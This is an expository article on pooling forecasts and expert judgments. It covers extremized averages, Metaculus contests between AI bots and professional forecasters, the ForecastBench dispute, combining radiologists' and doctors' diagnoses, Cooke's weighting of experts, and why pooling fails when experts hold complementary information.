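The Good Judgment Project averaged the probabilities first, then made the average more extreme by raising its odds to a power of 3 or 4. A mean forecast of 70% became 93% with a power of 3 and 97% with a power of 4. These powers are high partly because they also correct for averaging probabilities instead of log-odds, which pulls the result toward 50%. Making each person's forecast more extreme before averaging worked much less well, in part because a forecast of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds. The median was a close second to the extremized average.

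Satopää and five co-authors tested logit pooling in 2014 on forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the extremized version had the best Brier score. But a researcher who picks the extremizing power after seeing the results may fit the quirks of one set of questions. Sevilla wanted a value justified in advance, so he tested Neyman and Roughgarden's on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table gives the Brier scores.

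| Pooling method | All forecasts weighted equally | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Log-odds, extremized from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Log-odds, extremized from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Extremizing helped in both columns, and more so with a realistic starting estimate. The 36% is the share of these questions that resolved as "yes", which nobody knew beforehand, so the results in the bottom row look somewhat better than they should. But Sevilla found the share fairly stable over time, so past questions could have supplied a similar figure.

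Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the score by about 0.015, roughly three times as much as extremizing from 50%. Many people make a forecast and never update it, so it doesn't reflect what has happened since. The Good Judgment Project found the same problem and discounted forecasts so quickly that they lost most of their weight within days.

A power that suits one group can be too high for another. On a similar set of about 850 Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score, which was 0.131 instead of 0.130, but worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, from 0.409 to 0.430. A power of 1.5 did better in later tests. Metaculus users can see the community's forecast, so they probably share more information than people working alone, and their pooled forecast would need less correction. Neyman advised setting the power from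 data on similar forecasts, with the theory as a guide.

### Bias, noise and information

The tournament data also show how pooling improves forecasts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) applied many pooling methods to the data and used the bias-information-noise model to separate three possible sources of improvement.

In this model, bias is a general tendency to put probabilities too high or too low. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes, such as the effect of a misleading article or a careless reading of the question. Information is variation that is correlated with the outcomes, so a well-informed forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who gives every event a 60% probability when 40% of them happen has bias but no noise or information.

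Plain averaging improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of information. *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), the paper that introduced the model, had earlier found that noise reduction contributed consistently to the gains from training, teamwork and selection.

These results fit the mathematics of averaging, which cancels independent errors but not a shared bias. Extremizing recovers some of the confidence that averaging loses, but it doesn't reveal the information behind each forecast. Teams can do more because members may share that information when they explain their forecasts.

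### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus has pooled forecasts on both sides of a contest between people and AI. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy on the site, competes with a team of ten bots. Each bot is a program that uses one or more language models to search for news and estimate probabilities.

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of them. They had three days per question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. Each bot worked alone, could not see the professionals' forecasts, and had to answer in the last hour and a half, which gave it little time but slightly fresher news.

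Metaculus chose the ten bots by their scores on the questions that the professionals did not answer. Selecting the best members in advance avoids the hindsight problem. Metaculus then pooled each team's answers without extremizing, using the median for yes-or-no questions and an average for numerical ones.

The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. If an event happens after the bots gave it 70% and the professionals 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7 / 0.8), or about −13. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

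| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The 95% confidence interval for the spring result is −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even closer result in the summer, when chance alone would produce a gap at least as large more than 90% of the time.

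The professionals seem to do better against the bots when ranked individually than when compared as teams. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, even though the teams finished almost level. In summer, four of the ten did. Pooling therefore seems to have helped the bots more. A likely reason is that the professionals had already seen one another's forecasts, which left fewer separate errors for the median to cancel.

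Teams of bots also stopped improving at a small size. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores began to fall beyond ten bots and levelled off at around fifty bots. In summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the −0.26 of the top ten. As with averages of estimates, extra members help only if they are not too much worse than the best, and most of the 274 bots were too much worse. Many bots also depend on the same few language models. In a survey after the spring tournament, the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who replied all reported using a recent version of GPT-5, so their bots may well have made similar mistakes.

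### Pooling inside a single AI forecaster

A single bot may itself pool several forecasts. The bots that Metaculus runs as a baseline answer each question five times and combine the results. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of pooling in a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model search the news independently and produce separate forecasts. These forecasts vary a good deal, because one copy may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate.

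A plain average of the runs was hard to beat. When another copy of the model read all the forecasts and decided on a final answer, it did substantially worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. It did better when asked to find where the forecasts disagreed and run new searches to settle the disputed facts. This is closer to teamwork than to pooling, since the searches add evidence that can show which forecast is wrong.

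The models were also too cautious. They might answer 60% when 85% was justified, so the system finishes by extremizing.

Alur and colleagues then compared the system with prices on busy prediction markets, using 1,610 questions. The system was less accurate than the prices, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the prices alone. This is the same effect as giving a small weight to a weaker expert whose errors are different.

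### The dispute over ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and participants see a recent market price or community forecast for these questions.

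In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, the best of these, pools the forecasts of several models and has another model review their reasoning. It was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute warned that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results pointed to parity more than to an AI lead.

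The human score in this comparison is itself a pooled forecast, the median of 39 superforecasters' forecasts. Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' services, objects that it is a poor example of a pooled forecast. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, so AI systems have kept improving while the human score has stayed the same. The AI systems and the superforecasters also answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts.

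The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the project's randomised experiment strongly supports its objection about teamwork. The human median left out discussion, repeated updating and extremizing, all of which had improved forecasts in the earlier tournament. The July result therefore shows that AI systems match a basic pool of superforecasters, which is an easier standard to meet than their best organised team.

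Good Judgment also suggests that AI systems may be copying market prices. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how far copying could explain the scores. It used an index that gives 50 points for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight.

| Forecaster on market questions | Index, August 2026 |
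|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Ordinary models get nearly all their accuracy from the market price, and would do better if they copied it exactly. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. But copying cannot fully explain Cassi's score, which is nearly six points higher than a copier would get. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some of their written explanations mention them. Both Cassi and the superforecasters were adding their own evidence to an existing pool. Their leads over the market are uncertain, because a few of 527 entries would look better than the market by luck, and none passes a test that allows for this.

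Comparing index scores from different months can also mislead. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6. Their forecasts had not changed, but the index also reflects the difficulty of the whole set of questions, which had risen.

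Good Judgment cites better results for superforecasters when they work in their usual way. In a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market, while the company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. Before the September 2025 decision, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance when the market price was in the low 90s. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives them a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. Those scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting was unfinished. The samples are small, and more than a third of the gap in the Senate races comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner 52% and the market 43%.

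The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round of forecasts from superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should remove the objection that the data are old. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July comparison on 19 November.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots answer the same questions and can update their forecasts. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by late August a bot called laertes was leading the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a superforecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. AI systems finished the summer contest in first and second place, the first time an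 AI system had won the Cup (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

The winner of a season is picked as the best member in hindsight, so luck plays a part. Rankings also depend on how many questions people answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd among more than 1,100 participants in the spring, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. The specialised bots at the top of the summer table did far better, against people who could update their forecasts and look at the community's pooled forecast.

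## Do pooled specialists beat the best specialist, and how should they be weighted?

Most of the forecasters in those tournaments were not specialists in the subjects they forecast. Medicine gives a more direct test of pooled expertise, because many doctors can examine the same case independently and researchers can later check who was right.

### Radiologists reading the same mammograms

*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) used 182 mammograms (breast X-rays) that 101 American radiologists had read independently, for 16,813 readings in all. Each radiologist had decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, and the researchers knew which women had cancer. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without it. An individual radiologist who recalls more women catches more cancers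 but also raises more false alarms.

Wolf and colleagues drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and combined their decisions under three rules:

- Majority: recall the woman if more than half of the group votes to do so.
- Quorum: recall her if the share of votes for recall reaches a threshold. The researchers set it halfway between the group's average recall rates for women with and without cancer. With the averages above, the threshold would be about 55%, so a group of 15 would need nine votes instead of the majority's eight.
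- Weighted quorum: use a threshold, but give more accurate radiologists more weight.

The two quorum rules need information about past performance, so the researchers set the thresholds and weights on a random half of the mammograms and tested them on the other half, repeating this 2,500 times.

Under all three rules, groups caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists. They also did better on both measures than their own best member, even though larger groups are more likely to include an outstanding radiologist. The weighted quorum was slightly more accurate overall than the plain quorum, which was more accurate than the majority rule.

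The threshold also lets a clinic decide how to use the gain. The table shows two settings for groups of five.

| Who decides | Women with cancer recalled | Women without cancer recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Five, with a threshold set to catch more cancers | 86.1% | about the same |
| Five, with a threshold set to reduce false alarms | about the same | 22.6% |

The first setting cuts the share of missed cancers from 23.8% to 13.9%. This is a large gain, but smaller than independent errors would allow. If the five radiologists erred independently and every image were equally hard, a simple majority would recall about 91% of the women with cancer and only 21% of the others, which is better than either setting. Real radiologists tend to misread some of the same images, which also helps explain why the gains levelled off at about nine readers.

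The radiologists were reading a test set, so the results may not carry over fully to routine screening. Extra readings also take up specialists' time. Wolf and colleagues suggest starting with two readers and calling on a larger group only when those two disagree. Many European clinics use two readers, who discuss the cases they disagree on, but the data could not show whether voting beats that discussion.

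### When the doctors differ in skill

In 2016, Kurvers and colleagues found that pooling doctors' decisions beat the best doctor only when the doctors were similarly accurate. They tested the majority rule and a rule that follows the most confident doctor, according to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*. Similarly, an average of two experts' estimates beats the better expert only if the other is not too much worse. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018) reports the same pattern for X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine. When the readers' accuracy differed too much, their combined decision was worse than the best reader's.

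Weighted votes can solve this problem if someone knows how accurate each judge is. The weight that Wolf and colleagues used for a judge who is right with probability p is the log-odds of being right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each judge's weight is the log-odds of that judge being right. A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who is right half the time gets zero. Log-odds from independent evidence add up, so the side with the larger total weight is more likely to be right, provided that both answers start out equally likely.

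Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 70% of the time, all independently. A plain majority vote is right 89.0% of the time, slightly less often than the best judge alone. Weighting each vote by the log-odds that the judge is right raises this to 91.7%, because the weaker judges then overrule the best judge only when their combined evidence is stronger. This happens only when all four disagree with the best judge, since three of them have a combined weight of 2.54, compared with 3.05 for the best judge and the remaining weaker judge.

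Clinics often lack the records needed to calculate such weights. For yes-or-no decisions, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues found that they can instead use how often each person agrees with the others. If a doctor's colleagues are right 70% of the time and errors are independent, a doctor who is right 90% of the time will agree with each of them on 66% of cases, while one who is right 60% of the time will agree on only 54%. The method worked on data from breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge questions. It would fail if most of the group made the same mistakes, because someone who avoided them would look like a poor judge.

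Pooling can also make decisions more consistent. *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2021) found that groups differ less from one another than individual experts do. A patient's result therefore depends less on which doctors read the scan.

### Diagnoses with many possible answers

A mammogram reading is a yes-or-no decision, but a doctor diagnosing a fever must choose among many possible diseases. This can make voting more effective, because doctors who are wrong may all name different diseases. Suppose five doctors are each right 40% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, their majority vote would be less accurate than a single doctor, as Condorcet's theorem implies. But if no two wrong diagnoses matched, the correct diagnosis would need only two votes to win, and the group would be right at least 66% of the time.

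*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) tested pooling on 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. Users ranked the possible diagnoses for each case. To pool the lists, the researchers gave each person's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, then added up the weights for each diagnosis. They counted a list as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top three.

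Individuals were right on 62.5% of cases, groups of two on about 75%, groups of five on about 80% and groups of nine on 85.6%. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, which gave a pooled list up to three chances to be right but gave only one to a person who named a single disease. But when the researchers counted only the first choice of each person and group, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points.

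Barnett and colleagues also compared groups with specialists on 166 cases in the specialists' own fields, such as heart cases for cardiologists. Individual specialists were right 66.3% of the time and individual non-specialists 63.9%, so specialist training made little difference. Pairs of doctors and students from other fields were right 77.7% of the time, and groups of nine 85.5%. These groups beat the average specialist, which is easier than beating the best one, and the study did not test pooled specialists.

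Other research suggests the same but is hard to summarise. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to family doctors. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* (Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 15 studies of complex medical decisions and found their methods and outcomes too varied to judge how much pooling helps overall. Seven of the 15 studies used simulated patients.

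### Adding language models to a group of doctors

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) added AI models to groups of doctors from the same platform. The doctors had given 40,762 lists of diagnoses for 2,133 written cases, and five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases. The researchers weighted each model by its accuracy on a separate set of cases, but gave all doctors the same weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

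Four of the five models beat the average doctor, and the five models pooled beat 85% of doctors. Groups that combined doctors and models did better still. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor, and even the one model that was worse than the average doctor usually helped a little.

The mixed groups did well because doctors and models made different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a single doctor listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five doctors did so 55% to 65% of the time. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than a doctor and a model did.

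This result may not hold for current models, which are much stronger, because adding doctors helped the best of the five models least. The cases were chosen partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice. A review of 52 studies, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that a doctor working with an AI system beats both the doctor alone and the AI alone less often than researchers expected.

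### Cooke's method

Governments sometimes need estimates of quantities that nobody can measure yet, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to weight experts on such questions, known as the classical model. Officials have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It works in four steps:

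1. Each expert answers the questions of interest and about ten calibration questions from the same field, whose true answers become known later. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
2. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy, which is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. If seven of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, this probability is about 1 in 110,000.
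3. The analyst also scores how informative the answers are. Narrower ranges score higher.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. The pooled answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

In this made-up example, the cutoff for statistical accuracy is 0.05.

| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Final weight |
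|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 71% |
| B | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 29% |
| C | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 0.0003 | 0% |

Expert C gave very narrow ranges that rarely contained the truth. Such experts are common. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three-quarters of 530 experts had statistical accuracy below 0.05.

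Since the quantities of interest usually stay unknown, researchers test the method on the calibration questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to score the pooled answers. In Colson and Cooke (2017), *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weights set using 80% of the questions beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later updated the count to 42 of 49.

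These scores come from the method's own measure, which rewards both statistical accuracy and narrow ranges. In the 49 studies, performance weights did slightly worse than equal weights on statistical accuracy, averaging 0.43 against 0.54, but gave considerably narrower ranges. In a separate test, Eggstaff and colleagues avoided this measure by comparing only the middle estimates. Performance weighting came closer to the truth in 74% of comparisons on held-out questions.

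Some earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. One found an advantage in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck, and another found no significant difference across 40. Those tests removed one calibration question at a time, set the weights using the others and predicted the missing answer. Colson and Cooke argue that this method is unfair to performance weights and illustrate the problem with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve equal weight, and their pooled forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as credible, so the pooled chance of tails falls to 32% when the missing answer is a tail. The argument is sound, though Cooke is defending his own method.

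The evidence that performance-weighted pooling beats the best expert is weaker. When researchers set the weights and scored the results on the same questions, the best expert beat equal weights by a factor of 1.84 on the combined score, and performance weights beat the best expert by 1.83. In 12 of the 33 studies, the most common version of the method gave all the weight to one person. Colson and Cooke left a test of the best expert on held-out questions to future work.

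The method's advantage over equal weights was also largest when it put all its weight on one expert. Cooke's experts differ enormously in how well they judge their own uncertainty, whereas economists in a forecasting survey are similarly skilled. This may explain why relying on one expert worked here, even though an average usually beats the person with the best record. To check that the differences between experts were not just luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. By luck alone, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have ranked in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

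### Averages of distributions and averages of guesses

Much of the improvement in Cooke's studies comes from asking experts for ranges, even when all experts are weighted equally. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' middle estimates averaged 533, but averaging their full probability distributions gave a median close to 200.

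Across 570 predictions, the average of the middle estimates typically missed by 1.46 times as much as the equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times as much as the performance-weighted ones. Performance weights therefore reduced the typical miss by only about 12% compared with equal weights. The true reduction may be smaller, since this comparison seems to have used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

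Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges causes a different problem. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range runs from 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the value to be. Averaging the distributions instead keeps both possibilities.

### Select crowds

A select crowd is a simpler compromise between trusting one expert and averaging everyone. It is a plain average of the few judges with the best past results. Mannes and colleagues recommend using three to six people. In their laboratory and economic data, groups of that size almost always beat the person with the best record and often beat the average of a much larger crowd. In their 2014 paper, groups of five performed well across 90 data sets.

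This approach works because people can often tell who the better judges are, even when they cannot identify the best one. Whether to include everyone depends on how much the judges differ. The table shows the typical error for three panels of five unbiased, independent judges whose errors follow a bell curve.

| Who is averaged | Judges miss by 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | Judges miss by 10, 14, 18, 22, 26 | Judges miss by 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 |
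|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge only | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Top two | 7.8 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Top three | 7.0 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| All five | 6.4 | 8.4 | 14.8 |

When the judges are similar, averaging everyone works best. When they differ moderately, averaging the top three does slightly better. When they differ greatly, it is best to use the top judge alone, though averaging a few people is better if the ranking is uncertain.

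Jack Soll, who helped develop the idea of select crowds, says in Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that they are meant for cases with perhaps 30 to 100 opinions to choose from. The top ten bots in the Metaculus tournament were a select crowd of this kind.

An accurate judge who repeats what everyone else says adds little to a group, so individual accuracy may not be the best basis for choosing judges. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) measured how much each person improved the group's forecast. They kept only those who made it better and gave more weight to those who helped most. With 1,233 forecasters and almost 200 events, this method did better than equal weights or weights based on individual accuracy.

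Smaller groups can also do better when nobody knows who is most accurate. Mirta Galesic and colleagues found that five to seven randomly chosen people are likely to beat larger groups on questions such as who will win an election, according to the Santa Fe Institute. This can happen when a few questions mislead most people. Suppose four-fifths of the questions are easy and the rest are misleading, and each person has a 90% chance of getting an easy question right and a 40% chance of getting a misleading one right. One person would be right 80% of the time, and a majority vote of five people would be right 85.7% of the time. A majority vote of thousands would get every easy question right and every misleading one wrong, so it would also score 80%.

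### Does knowing the subject help?

All these methods rank people by their results rather than their credentials, and several studies of forecasting suggest that this is wise. Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts were no more accurate in their own specialities than outside them, and that simple statistical rules beat them. The experts did beat undergraduates who had read only short briefings, so some knowledge helped, but deeper specialisation added little.

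For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard online workers would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The experts' average prediction beat 96% of the individual experts. Experts with higher academic rank, more citations or more experience with similar experiments were no more accurate than the others. As a group, the experts predicted the size of the effects better than non-experts, but were no better at ranking the incentives from most to least effective.

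In a study by Goldstein and colleagues, the Good Judgment Project beat the intelligence community's prediction market by about 30%, using a pool of thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. The result therefore doesn't show that superforecasters beat professional analysts, though people often cite it as proof. A 2017 article by members of the project helped spread the mistake by describing the winners as superforecasters. In 2022, a representative of Good Judgment Inc. confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool.

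The project also pooled its forecasts differently, using a weighted and extremized formula that was the most accurate of about twenty methods on those questions, while the analysts' forecasts came from market prices alone. When the project's forecasts also came from a prediction market, its lead was small. Much of the 30% lead may therefore reflect better pooling, and the same formula might have improved the analysts' forecasts just as much.

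The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the two kinds of forecaster more directly. In 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics forecast threats to humanity and spent months trying to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and the median expert put it at 6%, a gap that the debate did little to narrow.

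Nobody can score those long-range forecasts yet, but by 2025 many of the tournament's short-term questions had been settled. The institute found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the two groups. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four such questions on AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. This is some evidence that subject knowledge helped, but anyone who expected faster progress would have done better on all four questions, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent tests.

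## What happens when each specialist holds a different piece of the answer?

The weights described so far keep each person's influence the same across questions. But a cardiologist who deserves a large say on heart cases may deserve almost none on rashes. When each person's knowledge varies this much between fields, a group can do better by choosing whom to rely on for each question.

### Sending each question to the right specialist

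Suppose ten specialists, each from a different field, take a test of yes-or-no questions that covers their ten fields equally. Each specialist is right 90% of the time in their own field and guesses on all other questions, getting half of them right.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One specialist answers everything | 54% |
| All ten vote, with a coin toss to break ties | 60% |
| Routing that finds the right specialist 80% of the time | 82% |
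| Perfect routing | 90% |

The vote is only slightly better than a lone specialist because nine guesses can outvote the one informed answer. Even when the relevant specialist is right, the group is right only 62% of the time.

Routing can beat the majority vote even if it usually picks the wrong specialist. If it finds the right specialist with probability q, and otherwise picks someone who guesses, the group scores 50% + 40% × q. This exceeds the majority vote's score once routing finds the right person more than about a quarter of the time. Choosing at random would find the right person a tenth of the time.

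These gains depend on specialists being much better in their own fields, and they are not always. In the study of teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, sending every case to the right specialist would have gained less than three percentage points over a random non-specialist, while pooling two non-specialists' lists of diagnoses gained about 14.

Routing gives a group expert-level breadth, but it also limits the group's accuracy in each field to that of its best specialist, because that person's answer is the group's answer. To do better, the group has to use the other members' answers too. Suppose everyone in the example were right 70% of the time outside their own field. If the group weighted each vote by that person's log-odds of being right in the field at hand, it would be right 95% of the time, overruling the specialist only when at least six of the other nine disagreed.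 If the others were right 60% of the time, the same method would be right 90.4% of the time, barely better than routing. If they only guessed, their votes would have zero weight and the method would be the same as routing.

### Two experts who both say 50%

Some questions can't be answered by any one specialist. Suppose one engineer knows whether a bolt has a metric or an imperial thread, and another knows which thread the nut has. The nut fits only if the threads match. If both threads are equally common and the bolt's thread is unrelated to the nut's, each engineer alone can only guess whether they match.

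| Bolt | Nut | First engineer's estimate that it fits | Second engineer's estimate | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Metric | 50% | 50% | yes |
| Metric | Imperial | 50% | 50% | no |
| Imperial | Metric | 50% | 50% | no |
| Imperial | Imperial | 50% | 50% | yes |

Both engineers are honest and reason perfectly, and between them they know the answer for certain. But their estimates are the same in all four cases, so no rule that uses only those estimates can tell a fit from a misfit. Averaging the estimates gives 50%, and so does extremizing from a starting estimate of 50%.

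Computer scientists call this the XOR example, after a logical operation that compares two bits (zeros or ones) and gives 1 if they differ. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, use it to show how badly pooling can fail. They describe such situations with an information structure, which specifies the possible states of the world and their probabilities, what each expert sees in each state, and the quantity the experts are estimating. This example has four equally likely states, each engineer sees one thread, and the quantity is 1 if the nut fits and 0 if it does not.

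Knowing the information structure would not help someone who sees only the two estimates. They need to ask the engineers a different question. Either engineer could say which thread they have seen, or answer "If the other part is metric, will it fit?" with complete confidence. One word from each is enough to tell whether the parts fit, but groups often fail to ask for such information or mention it.

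### Substitutes and complements

The engineers' knowledge is an extreme case of informational complements, where each piece of evidence is worth more to someone who already has the other. With informational substitutes, each piece is worth less once the other is known, because the two overlap or point to the same thing.

Neyman and Roughgarden measure the value of evidence by how much it reduces the expected squared error of the starting estimate. For the bolt and nut, always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.25. Learning one thread leaves the error at 0.25, and learning the second reduces it to zero, so all of the reduction comes with the second piece.

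In one example, two people each see a different flip of the same coin and estimate its long-run share of heads, which is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Neyman and Roughgarden calculate that someone who sees heads should estimate 67%, while someone who knows that both flips were heads should estimate 75%.

Suppose two regional managers each estimate their company's total sales. Each region usually sells 100 units, so the starting estimate is 200. The northern manager has sold 110 and expects the usual 100 from the south, so she forecasts 210. The southern manager has sold 130 and forecasts 230. The true total is 240, which is higher than both forecasts and their average, 220. Someone who knows the starting estimate can find the total by adding each forecast's difference from it, 10 and 30, to 200. This doubles the average's distance from the starting estimate, which is called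 extremizing by a factor of 2.

The table compares these cases with one in which both managers have the complete sales report. The full gain is the improvement available to someone who knows everything both experts know. The last column shows the result of extremizing by a factor of 1.29, which is explained below.

| What the two experts know | Gain from one expert's evidence | Extra gain from the other's | Gain from averaging their estimates | Gain from extremizing the average |
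|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have the complete sales report | 100% | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Each has seen one coin flip | 67% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Each knows one region's sales | 50% | 50% | 75% | 87% |
| One knows the bolt, the other the nut | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Pooling can recover knowledge that no single expert has if the pieces simply add up, but it fails when the meaning of one piece depends on another. Someone who sees only the forecasts often cannot tell which situation applies. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a patient who takes five tests for a disease. Two tests may tend to give false positives together, so counting both exaggerates the evidence, while two others may detect different sub-types and complement each other. A doctor who does not know how the tests are related cannot work out the right probability of disease from the results.

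The distinction between substitutes and complements also affects prediction markets, where traders profit by moving the price toward the truth. According to *Informational Substitutes* (2017), which defines both terms formally, traders whose evidence consists of strong substitutes rush to trade on it, because it loses value once others have traded on theirs. Traders with strong complements wait as long as possible, because their evidence becomes more valuable after others have revealed theirs. Markets may therefore be slowest to combine complementary evidence, which averaging cannot combine at all.

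### What a pooling rule can guarantee

No pooling rule can guarantee an improvement on the starting estimate for every information structure, because of cases like the bolt and nut. Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a condition that rules out such cases while assuming little else about the experts.

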